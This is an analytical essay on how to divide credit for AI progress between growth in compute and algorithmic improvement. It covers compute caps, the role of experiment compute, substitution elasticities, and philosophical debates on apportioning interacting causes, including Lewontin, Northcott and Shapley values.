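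The relevant rate for a cap on the size of training runs is the fixed-compute rate. Over those eight years it was about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold at the growing frontier. A cap would therefore stay effective for longer than the usual estimates imply, and Tillman sees less need to combine it with a ban on algorithmic research. Sanderson and colleagues are more cautious. They expect hardware restrictions to slow progress but not stop it, because compute-independent advances would continue.

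Tillman is more pessimistic about plans that let training runs grow while holding algorithms back. Larger runs make scale-dependent algorithms easier to notice, because even a clumsy version can far outperform a well-tuned predecessor. If nobody had invented the Transformer, a poor implementation today might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and researchers would almost certainly notice.

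The past rate of algorithmic progress may also be a poor predictor of the future rate. If each level of compute makes a different set of algorithms useful, the sets that become useful at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP could be richer or poorer than the earlier ones. Tillman therefore thinks scale dependence could raise or lower estimates of how fast algorithms would improve on fixed compute, for example if AI systems took over the research.

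Cunningham and colleagues give another reason for doubt, which is that the growth of compute may have determined which algorithms people looked for. Researchers have little reason to search for an algorithm that needs more compute than anyone can buy, and they couldn't test one if they found it. Because budgets grew every year, the methods worth developing were those that suit large runs. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Progress at fixed compute could then be faster than it was while compute was growing.

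## What if compute also produces the better algorithms?

A developer that buys more chips can train a bigger model, and it can also run more experiments to find better training methods. The bigger model is the direct effect of compute on progress, and the better methods are its indirect effect. The methods in the previous sections treat compute and algorithms as separate inputs, so they credit everything the experiments found to algorithms. (Scale dependence is a different problem, because there larger runs make an existing algorithm more valuable.)

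In the running example, compute grew by four factors of ten and algorithmic efficiency by two factors of ten, so compute's logarithmic share is 66.7 percent. If one of the two efficiency factors came from growth in the compute used for experiments, compute accounts for five of the six factors, or 83.3 percent.

If compute's direct share is s and experiment compute explains a fraction m of algorithmic progress, compute's total share is s + m(1 − s). For a given m, the correction is larger when algorithms' direct share, 1 − s, is larger. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, setting m to one half raises compute's share from 59 to 80 percent. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it rises from 41 to 71 percent.

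### How much of the research depends on compute?

AI companies use most of their research and development compute outside the training runs that researchers usually count. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they took 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and the split in operations is probably less uneven because experiments leave chips idle more often.

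Researchers contributed to algorithmic progress too, so the fraction to credit to compute depends on how much weight each input has in research and how fast each has grown. A large experiment budget alone doesn't determine that fraction.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's weight equals its share of spending. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would give compute a weight of 59 percent. But Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI that gives compute only 33 percent and researchers 67. Pay other than salary may explain much of the difference. If salaries are 40 percent of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, labour's share of the spending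 rises to 64 percent.

Compute has also grown faster than staff. OpenAI's workforce grew about 1.6-fold a year, while its research and training compute grew about 3.3-fold, nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon. Compute explains 56 percent of the growth in research effort if its weight is 33 percent, and 78 percent if its weight is 59 percent. Assuming that compute explains half is therefore fairly cautious, at least for OpenAI. In the running example, 56 percent would give compute a total share of 85 percent, and 78 percent would give it 93 percent.

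### A model in which experiments drive all algorithmic progress

Whitfill and colleagues go further in the time-horizon model mentioned at the start. They assume that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

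growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Researchers don't appear in the equation, so compute's total share of progress is 100 percent by assumption. The assumption also rules out a runaway in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more compute.

The model predicts that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes researchers, and there the slowdown is still about 45 percent. We can compare both results with a case where algorithms keep improving at their old rate, using the estimate of 0.95 for λ/β from the version with researchers.

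| What happens to algorithms when compute growth halves | Slowdown in time-horizon growth | Doubling time, if it was 7 months before |
|---|---|---|
| They depend only on experiment compute | 50% | 14 months |
| They depend on experiment compute and researchers | 45% | 13 months |
| They keep improving at the old rate | 26% | 9 months |

About half of the predicted slowdown therefore comes from the indirect effect.

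The experimental evidence supports only the model's direct effect. The researchers plotted time horizon against training compute, both in logarithms, for two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose recipes are nearly the same at every size. A single slope fitted all the lines well. It explained 91 percent of the variation within each group, and 95 percent after they corrected for models that had too little training text for their size. Since the algorithms are fixed within a family, this test can't show whether running more experiments produces better algorithms.

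The estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year doesn't depend on this assumption either. It comes from dividing the growth rate of the time horizon by the slope to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtracting the growth rate of training compute. The result is 1.265 in natural logarithms, with a 95 percent interval from 0.667 to 3.614, or 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute's direct share could be anywhere from 31 to 71 percent.

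The slope may also fall as compute grows, since the fitted lines flatten somewhat at the top. Allowing for this puts the week-long time horizon seven years later than the trend suggests, compared with two years in the main model. Both delays are based on the OpenAI projection, in which compute grows close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Spending has not slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

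### How much compute did known inventions need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
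| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them, though some needed a very large cluster for a short time.

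About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if a regulator had capped the compute for each at what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A hardware cap of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. The Transformer fits under the GPT-2 cap because its inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, but the Chinchilla study doesn't. Barnett concludes from these counts that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

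The indirect effect could still be large. Measuring it would require estimating what researchers would have found if experiment compute had never grown, and a GPT-2-sized cap is far above 2012 levels. The 27 innovations that took a significant number of operations each used at least 2 × 10^18 FLOP, about a thousand times the training compute of 2012 according to the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. Some researchers would have managed with less than they used. But the FLOP counts leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that tested the inventions at larger scale.

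Josephson (2025), a coauthor of Sanderson and colleagues' study, thinks this later work is essential and argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. He roughly estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain.

Josephson also discusses an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer and fewer experiments can be close to frontier size. He replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many gains that matter at scale. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* thinks careful work could in principle predict a large gain at scale from experiments that show little or no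 gain. It is unclear how often this works in practice.

Compute per innovation has grown more slowly than frontier training compute, which is some evidence that useful experiments don't have to stay close to frontier size. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), while frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. The comparison is tentative because Barnett's totals exclude larger validation experiments in later papers.

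### Can researchers replace experiments?

A company that can't get more chips for experiments could hire more researchers to design better experiments and choose among them more carefully. If this works well, progress depends less on experiment compute and the indirect effect is smaller.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily compute can replace labour. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, adding more of one doesn't help without more of the other.

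To apply this to the running example, suppose experiment compute and the number of researchers each grew 100-fold, both have equal weight in research, and efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. The table shows how many factors of ten of effective compute we would have lost if either all compute or the number of researchers had stayed the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Efficiency gain without more experiment compute | Lost without compute growth | Lost without more researchers |
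|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× | 74% | 8% |
| 1 | 10× | 83% | 17% |
| 0 | 1× | 100% | 33% |

The 83 percent is the corrected share from the start of this section, which therefore assumes an elasticity of 1.

The 2.58 in the top row is an estimate by Whitfill and Wu, who studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to find out whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The companies raised their compute per employee by a larger proportion than relative prices changed, as companies do when two inputs are substitutes.

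A second version of their model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that research depends on how many near-frontier-size experiments a company can afford, rather than on raw compute. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and frontier experiments perfect complements.

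The data can't settle which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company and year, and the companies don't publish most of the necessary figures. Whitfill and Wu take research compute to be one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute outside its final runs as on them. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't change the estimated elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio is a bigger problem for the second version, because it means that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

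The high estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. The paper nevertheless describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar. In the forum comments, Whitfill accepts a related objection, that better algorithms also let a company do more research with each chip. The original calculation therefore understated how much cheaper research compute had become. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of the paper's authors, call the findings inconclusive.

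AI systems that run on compute are also starting to do researchers' work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI systems take over more of the research, some of the progress credited to researchers in the table will also depend on compute.

### Better algorithms also bring in more compute

Causation also runs in the other direction, because some inventions made large training runs possible. A recurrent network must process the tokens of a training passage in order, which makes the work hard to divide among many chips, while a Transformer can process them all at once.

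Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list are methods for spreading a training run over many chips. They give the same mathematical result as ordinary training, so they don't reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given loss and, by definition, have no compute-equivalent gain. Their effect shows up only in the larger compute budgets they made usable, which is counted as progress from compute.

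Better algorithms also give companies more reason to buy compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that if the same amount of compute yields a better model, larger training runs become more profitable. It was responding to commentators who expected DeepSeek's efficient models to reduce demand for chips. The argument applies to methods that still help at the largest scale. Distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper, so it gives companies less reason to train bigger models.

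Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly improving, so greater efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. But this doesn't show that better algorithms caused the rise, and spending may not keep rising as algorithms improve. Spending on computers grew to about 1 percent of US output by 2000 as computing became cheaper, then fell as a share of output even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI expects AI to be different if it can replace human labour on a large scale, and otherwise expects the market to saturate.

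If companies buy more compute because their algorithms are good, that would also produce the correlation behind the selection bias that Whitfill described for observational studies.

### Why the shares can add up to more than 100 percent

Suppose again that experiment compute produced one of the two factors of ten in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that better algorithms produced one of the four factors of ten in compute, by attracting investors and making huge runs practical.

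If compute had never grown, algorithms would have improved only 10-fold, and effective compute would have grown by one factor of ten instead of six. Compute's total effect is therefore five of the six factors, or 83.3 percent. If algorithms had never improved, effective compute would have grown only 1,000-fold, which is three factors of ten, so the total effect of algorithms is the other three, or 50 percent. The two shares add up to 133.3 percent.

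The arithmetic is correct, because two of the six factors needed both compute and algorithms and so count towards both totals. Cunningham and colleagues define a total elasticity as a sum over all the paths by which one variable affects another, so compute's total effect includes the path from compute through algorithms to capability.

The shares add up to 100 percent again if we credit each effect to whatever started the chain that led to it. In the example, compute would have grown by three factors of ten on its own, and algorithms would have improved by one. Each factor of ten in compute adds a quarter of a factor of ten in algorithms, and each factor of ten in algorithms adds half a factor of ten in compute. The three independent factors of compute therefore add 0.75 factors of algorithmic progress, which add 0.375 factors of compute, and so on in ever smaller amounts.

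| | Factors of ten in effective compute | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of compute | 5 | 83.3% |
| Total effect of algorithms | 3 | 50.0% |
| Everything that began with independent growth in compute | 4.29 | 71.4% |
| Everything that began with independent progress in algorithms | 1.71 | 28.6% |

The last two shares add up to 100 percent, but they measure the influence of whatever drives the loop from outside, such as cheaper chips and researchers' own ideas. They also depend on two invented numbers, the quarter and the half. The quarter is very uncertain because Whitfill and Wu's elasticities conflict. The half depends partly on how much a better model raises a developer's budget, which Cunningham and colleagues say is hard to estimate because investors finance most of the spending based on their expectations.

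## Is there a correct way to divide jointly produced progress?

There is no sensible way to say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. If the rectangle is 2 metres wide and 3 metres high, every one of its 6 square metres needs both dimensions. Questions about change are easier to answer. For example, widening the rectangle to 5 metres would add 9 square metres.

Suppose the height also grows, to 4 metres, so the area rises from 6 to 20 square metres. The new width alone would have added 9 square metres and the new height alone would have added 2. The other 3 are in the corner, which exists only because both dimensions grew. Effective compute is like this rectangle, with physical compute as its width and algorithmic efficiency as its height, and the corner is the interaction term. Anyone who divides the growth in area has to decide what to do with the corner. Biologists and philosophers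 were arguing about whether such a decision can be correct long before the question came up for AI.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes mortar while the other lays bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin was criticizing attempts to work out how much of a person's height or IQ comes from genes and how much from environment. When causes interact, he wrote, it becomes "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

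Biologists had tried to avoid the problem with the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides up the differences within a population instead of one individual's trait. Lewontin objected that the result depends on which genes and environments the population contains. Likewise, if every AI developer trained with the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between their models, however much more compute would improve them all.

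He recommended studying the norm of reaction instead, a table of the trait's value for each combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for AI is a set of scaling curves, one for each generation of algorithms. The four-cell table is the smallest version of this.

He allowed one exception, when the gap between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The effects of genotype and environment then add, and the division no longer depends on the population. But he thought researchers assume this far too easily, for example after finding little interaction in a narrow range of environments. When he plotted data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, the lines for different genotypes often crossed.

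The logarithmic split relies on this exception because it assumes that a better algorithm brings the same factor of improvement at every scale. But a change of unit can't remove every interaction. In the scale-dependent example, the new algorithm makes no difference on the old budget and lowers reducible loss from 0.396 to 0.277 on the new one. Changing the unit can change the size of a difference but can't make a zero difference nonzero, so these contributions don't add in any unit. The same is true for the fruit flies whose lines cross.

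Taylor (2006) complains in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate the effects we observe from the factors we could measure. The language-model study has a similar weakness, because it infers algorithmic progress from publication dates without measuring any algorithm.

In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed that we can ask how much each cause contributed only if the causes work in commensurable ways. A physicist can compare gravity and electricity because both exert a force on a particle, and forces add, but genes and fertiliser have no such common unit.

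Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, thinks a common unit is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing how much two causes contributed. Suppose he calls his small dog just as a huge gust of wind blows it towards him. Calls and gusts have no common unit, but we can still compare how far each would have moved the dog. Now suppose two lightning bolts, one larger than the other, trigger a chemical reaction that neither could have triggered alone. Energy is a common unit, yet the larger bolt deserves no extra credit, because it would have achieved nothing without the smaller one. Northcott's test is whether at least one of the causes could have produced some of the effect without the other.

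Compute and algorithms pass this test in the running example, because each lowers the loss on its own. They fail it if we measure progress only by whether the loss is below 0.3, because getting there takes both. They are then like the lightning bolts, and compute gets no more credit for its 10,000-fold growth than algorithms get for their 100-fold growth.

Being able to compare two causes doesn't mean that they divide the total between them. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause C as

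E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the level of the effect, C₁ the actual level of the cause, C₀ a baseline level and W the background conditions. Compute's strength is 0.602 if the old algorithms are the background and 0.380 if the new ones are. He also offers a relative version, which divides the strength by the level of the effect with the cause present. For the time horizon in the running example, with the other factor already at its new level, compute's relative strength is 99.7 percent and that of algorithms is 94.2 percent. Nothing has gone wrong when these add up to 194 percent, because the definition never required them to add up to 100.

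The definition also explains the problem with the rectangle. Asking how much of its area is due to its width implicitly uses a rectangle of zero width as the baseline. That rectangle has no area, so the width gets credit for all 6 square metres, and by the same reasoning so does the height. Northcott thinks people use the same kind of baseline when they compare a plant with no plant and conclude that we can't weigh genes against environment.

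### Should we report shares at all?

One option is to publish only the four losses (1.000, 0.631, 0.398 and 0.251). Readers can then subtract to find how much higher the loss would have been under a cap on compute, or how much a bigger compute budget would have lowered it with the old algorithms. A percentage adds only a rule for assigning the overlap, and readers may not know which rule was used.

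*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) defends a general version of this view, arguing that we should not think of one event as more of a cause than another. The five philosophers imagine that one of them supplied the guiding idea but did almost no work, a second put in most of the hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. It is hard to say who contributed most. The first may deserve the most gratitude for her idea, but she should probably also do the revisions, since she has done so little else.

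Philosophers have proposed many measures of causal contribution, including how necessary the cause was, how close it came to being sufficient, and how near it was in time. Baron and colleagues point out that these measures disagree, and that we could report whichever one we choose directly, without mentioning degrees of causation. In the running example, compute alone achieves 80.4 percent of the gain, which roughly measures its sufficiency, and removing it would lose 50.7 percent, which roughly measures its necessity. The Shapley value averages the two, so by this argument it is less useful than reporting both.

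They also argue that no overall ranking of causes could combine all the measures, citing Arrow's theorem, a result about voting which shows that no method of combining several rankings into one satisfies four plausible conditions. This argument has little force here. Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three things to rank, and it deals with rankings, whereas the gains from compute and algorithms are amounts on a common scale. With two factors, necessity and sufficiency in this sense always give the same order, because the difference between compute and algorithms is the same on both measures.

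Reporting amounts doesn't always avoid the problem either. If several people pollute a lake, we can say how much of the pollution each person caused, because litres of toxic waste add up. But if two factors interact, people disagree about how much of the improvement each one caused.

Their claim covers only particular events. They find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in a given population. By that standard, we can still say that a tenfold increase in compute generally lowers loss more than a year of algorithmic research does, even if we refuse to divide credit for GPT-3 between compute and algorithms.

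A practical objection to publishing only the cells is that with many factors nobody can read the whole table, and somebody will summarise it.

### Shares as an agreed rule

Supporters of the Shapley value can defend it as a convention without claiming that it measures anything. The convention is for cases where people need a single split and want a rule that nobody chose to suit the result. The axioms narrow the possible conventions down to one.

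People who try to do the most good with their money have debated this question at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues against relying on counterfactual impact, the value of the world with a given person minus its value without them. Others had already pointed out that this measure can give paradoxical results when several people are involved, and he thinks the Shapley value does better in such cases.

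Suppose a project is worth 100 and needs two donors, who would each pay 60. If each expects the other to pay, each sees a gain of 100 for a cost of 60, so both pay, and they spend 120 on something worth 100. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* page warns about this kind of double counting. The Shapley value credits each donor with only 50, so neither would pay 60. A later post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation.

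Critics on the forum dispute it. If the other donor has already paid and can't get the money back, the remaining donor can buy 100 of value for 60, so refusing because the Shapley value is only 50 would be a mistake. On this view, Shapley values are useful for assigning credit afterwards or judging someone's track record, but choosing what to fund requires a better estimate of the counterfactual. Donors who coordinate fully can treat themselves as a single agent, in which case the two methods agree.

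Forecasters and regulators are in the same position as the remaining donor. They want to know what will happen if compute grows more slowly, and they have no other party to persuade. The argument for the Shapley value is stronger when a company divides a bonus between its hardware team and its research team, because the people on those teams have claims to a share, which compute and algorithms do not.

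### What carries over from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions, which has led to a similar dispute. The players are the model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and the payoff is the model's output. Only some of the objections to this use matter for dividing AI progress.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that researchers define the absence of an input in many ways, which give very different results. They think this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless. In one of their examples, the model outputs y² and never uses x. A popular method still gives x half of the credit, because it averages over the data, and in the data y can be inferred from x.

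Sundararajan and Najmi recommend setting each absent input to a fixed baseline value. The studies of AI progress already do this, since an absent factor keeps its old level, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to them. Sundararajan and Najmi also compare their method with integrated gradients, which also uses a baseline and follows a straight line from it to the final state. In the running example, integrated gradients gives compute 73.4 percent if the line is straight in compute and efficiency, and 66.7 percent if it is straight in their logarithms. So fixing the baseline still leaves more than one method.

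Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that calculating a Shapley value can require combinations of inputs that never occur, where the model's behaviour may be meaningless. They cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but look fair in the explanation, because the explanation also tests unrealistic ones. The objection applies fully to AI progress, because a 2012 algorithm on a 2023 budget is such a combination, and its loss depends on how someone extrapolates.

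*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that explanation differs here from game theory, in which any group of players may form. If we decide that the new algorithms could not have run on the old hardware and exclude that combination, the only order left puts compute first, and compute's share rises from 65.5 to 80.4 percent.

Kumar and colleagues also show that listing the same information twice changes the result. Suppose an analyst counts training operations and the electricity used for them as separate players, although the two always rise together and either one alone has the same effect as both. In the running example, operations and electricity together get 70.5 percent, five points more than compute got as a single player.

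*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can rank above relevant ones when both the inputs and the output are yes-or-no. This isn't a problem for dividing AI progress by a pass-or-fail test, provided that new compute and new algorithms never make a model worse. In that case, a factor that isn't needed for any way of passing adds nothing to any combination, so its Shapley value is zero.

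### Do symmetry and additivity make sense for causes?

With two factors, the symmetry axiom only determines how to split the interaction. If we drop symmetry and keep the other axioms, compute can get the gain it produces alone plus any fraction of the interaction. In the running example, compute's gain alone is 0.602 and the interaction is −0.222, so compute's share could be from 50.7 to 80.4 percent.

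Northcott's lightning bolt example gives a causal reason for treating the factors equally, but not for giving each of them half. Removing either bolt would have prevented the whole reaction, so each was responsible for 100 percent of it. To get 50 percent each, we also need the rule that the shares add up to the total. That rule makes sense for dividing money, because nobody can pay out more than there is, but the effects of individual causes don't have to add up to the total.

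Symmetry also leaves out any causal link between the factors. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If experiment compute produced the better algorithms, compute has to come first and its share is 80.4 percent. If better algorithms attracted the money for more compute, algorithms come first and compute's share is 50.7 percent. There is evidence for both causal links, so the proposal doesn't settle which share is correct, but it shows that weighting the orders equally is a substantive assumption about causes.

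Additivity is easier to justify. If we measure loss on English text plus loss on code, the effect of more compute on the sum is the sum of its effects on each, whichever algorithms we hold fixed. Any fixed weighted average of the two orders is also additive, so additivity is no reason to prefer equal weights.

The sum also has to be meaningful, and a sum of scores on unrelated benchmarks may not be. Kumar and colleagues quote a game-theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without additivity, though, the other axioms allow a crude rule that gives idle players nothing and everyone else an equal share. Compute would then get 50 percent of all progress to which both factors contributed, even if algorithms had barely improved.

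### Shares that answer a particular question

One view is that a share is well defined once we state the question, the baseline and the unit. It is a middle position between giving up on shares and adopting one by convention.

In Northcott's invented data on plants, the analysis of variance always ranks fertiliser above breed as a cause of height. But suppose a farmer can afford to upgrade only one of them. For one pair of possible upgrades, fertiliser adds 7.5 units of height and breed adds 2.5. For another pair, fertiliser adds 3 and breed adds 5. The better choice depends on which upgrades are on offer, so relying on a general ranking of the two causes could lead to the wrong purchase. Northcott concludes that we can apportion responsibility for a single plant's height, as long as we accept that there is no canonical way to do it.

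Other work suggests the same. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that philosophers are wrong to look for a single causal relation, because events can depend on each other in many ways. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds two equally valid explanations for the predictions of even a trivial model, one based on the average importance of each word and one on the smallest set of words sufficient for the prediction. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, keeps the Shapley value but adapts it to the context in which someone asks for an explanation.

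We also have to say whether the question is about the past or the future. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, separate the effects a cause will have from the causes of something that has already happened. A compute share describes the past, but people often use it as if it described the future. Kumar and colleagues give an example of how this fails. A model scores a person by 2 − (x − 1)², and the person has x = 1. Here x gets a positive Shapley value, so raising x might seem to help, but the score is already at its maximum.

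In the running example, compute supplied about two thirds of the past gain, but the next 1 percent of compute and the next 1 percent of algorithmic efficiency each lower reducible loss by 0.1 percent. Whether to buy chips or hire researchers therefore depends on what each percent costs, not on compute's share of the past gain. In the scale-dependent example, ten times the compute lowers reducible loss by 19 percent with the new algorithm and by 14 percent with the old one, so the effect of adding chips also depends on the algorithm they run.

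The main weakness of this view is that it lets people choose the question that gives them the number they want. Someone who believes in scaling can put compute first and report 80.4 percent. Stating the question helps only if people repeat it when they cite the number, and they rarely do. The answer to most of the useful questions is also an amount, such as a loss of 0.398, so they need no percentage.

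### What survives the interaction

Some conclusions don't depend on the order or the unit. Compute contributed more than algorithms in both orders and in any unit that improves whenever the loss falls, because old algorithms with new compute reach a lower loss than new algorithms with old compute.

The sign of each effect also doesn't depend on the order in the running example, since each factor helps whether it comes first or last. In other cases it can. Suppose the new algorithm in the scale-dependent example were slightly worse than the old one on the old budget, with a loss of 1.05 instead of 1.00. Algorithms' share would then be −7 percent if they came first and 16.5 percent if they came last. This is Lewontin's case of the crossing lines, and the only accurate answer is that the new algorithm hurts small runs and helps large ones.

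For the size of a share, we can report the lowest and highest values that the different orders give:

| Case | Lowest share | Highest share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, 2012 RNN to GPT-3, loss | 72% | 81% | 9 points |
| Compute, scale-dependent example, loss | 83.5% | 100% | 16.5 points |
| Compute, running example, loss | 50.7% | 80.4% | 30 points |
| Hardware, SAT solvers, problems solved | 33% | 67% | 33 points |
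| Compute, running example, time horizon in minutes | 6% | 99.7% | 94 points |

A range is useful if a decision would be the same at both ends. The range of 72 to 81 percent is narrow enough for most purposes. The running example's range puts compute's share of the gain at half or more, but that would not help a forecaster whose plans depend on whether the share is above 70 percent. The range for the time horizon is useless because it includes almost every possible share.

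With two factors, the width of the range is the interaction's share of the total gain. If the effects of compute and algorithms multiply and each alone would double the outcome, the range is 33 percentage points wide. If each alone would raise the outcome tenfold, it is 82 points wide. For an outcome that grows by large multiples, like the time horizon, the range is therefore nearly useless after a few years of progress. Shorter periods give narrower ranges, as in the ten-round version of the running example, but such a range describes one particular path from the old model to the new one.

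With three or more factors, each factor's range runs from its lowest to its highest share over all the orders in which the factors can be added. When we split the algorithmic gain equally between architecture and data quality, architecture's share of the loss reduction ranges from 8.7 to 27.5 percent, and compute's range stays the same.

All these ranges assume that we know the four cells. If extrapolation could only place the loss between 0.35 and 0.45 for the old algorithms with new compute, and between 0.58 and 0.68 for the new algorithms with old compute, compute's share could be anywhere from 44 to 87 percent. Better experiments could narrow this to between 50.7 and 80.4 percent, but no further, because that range remains even when all four cells are known.
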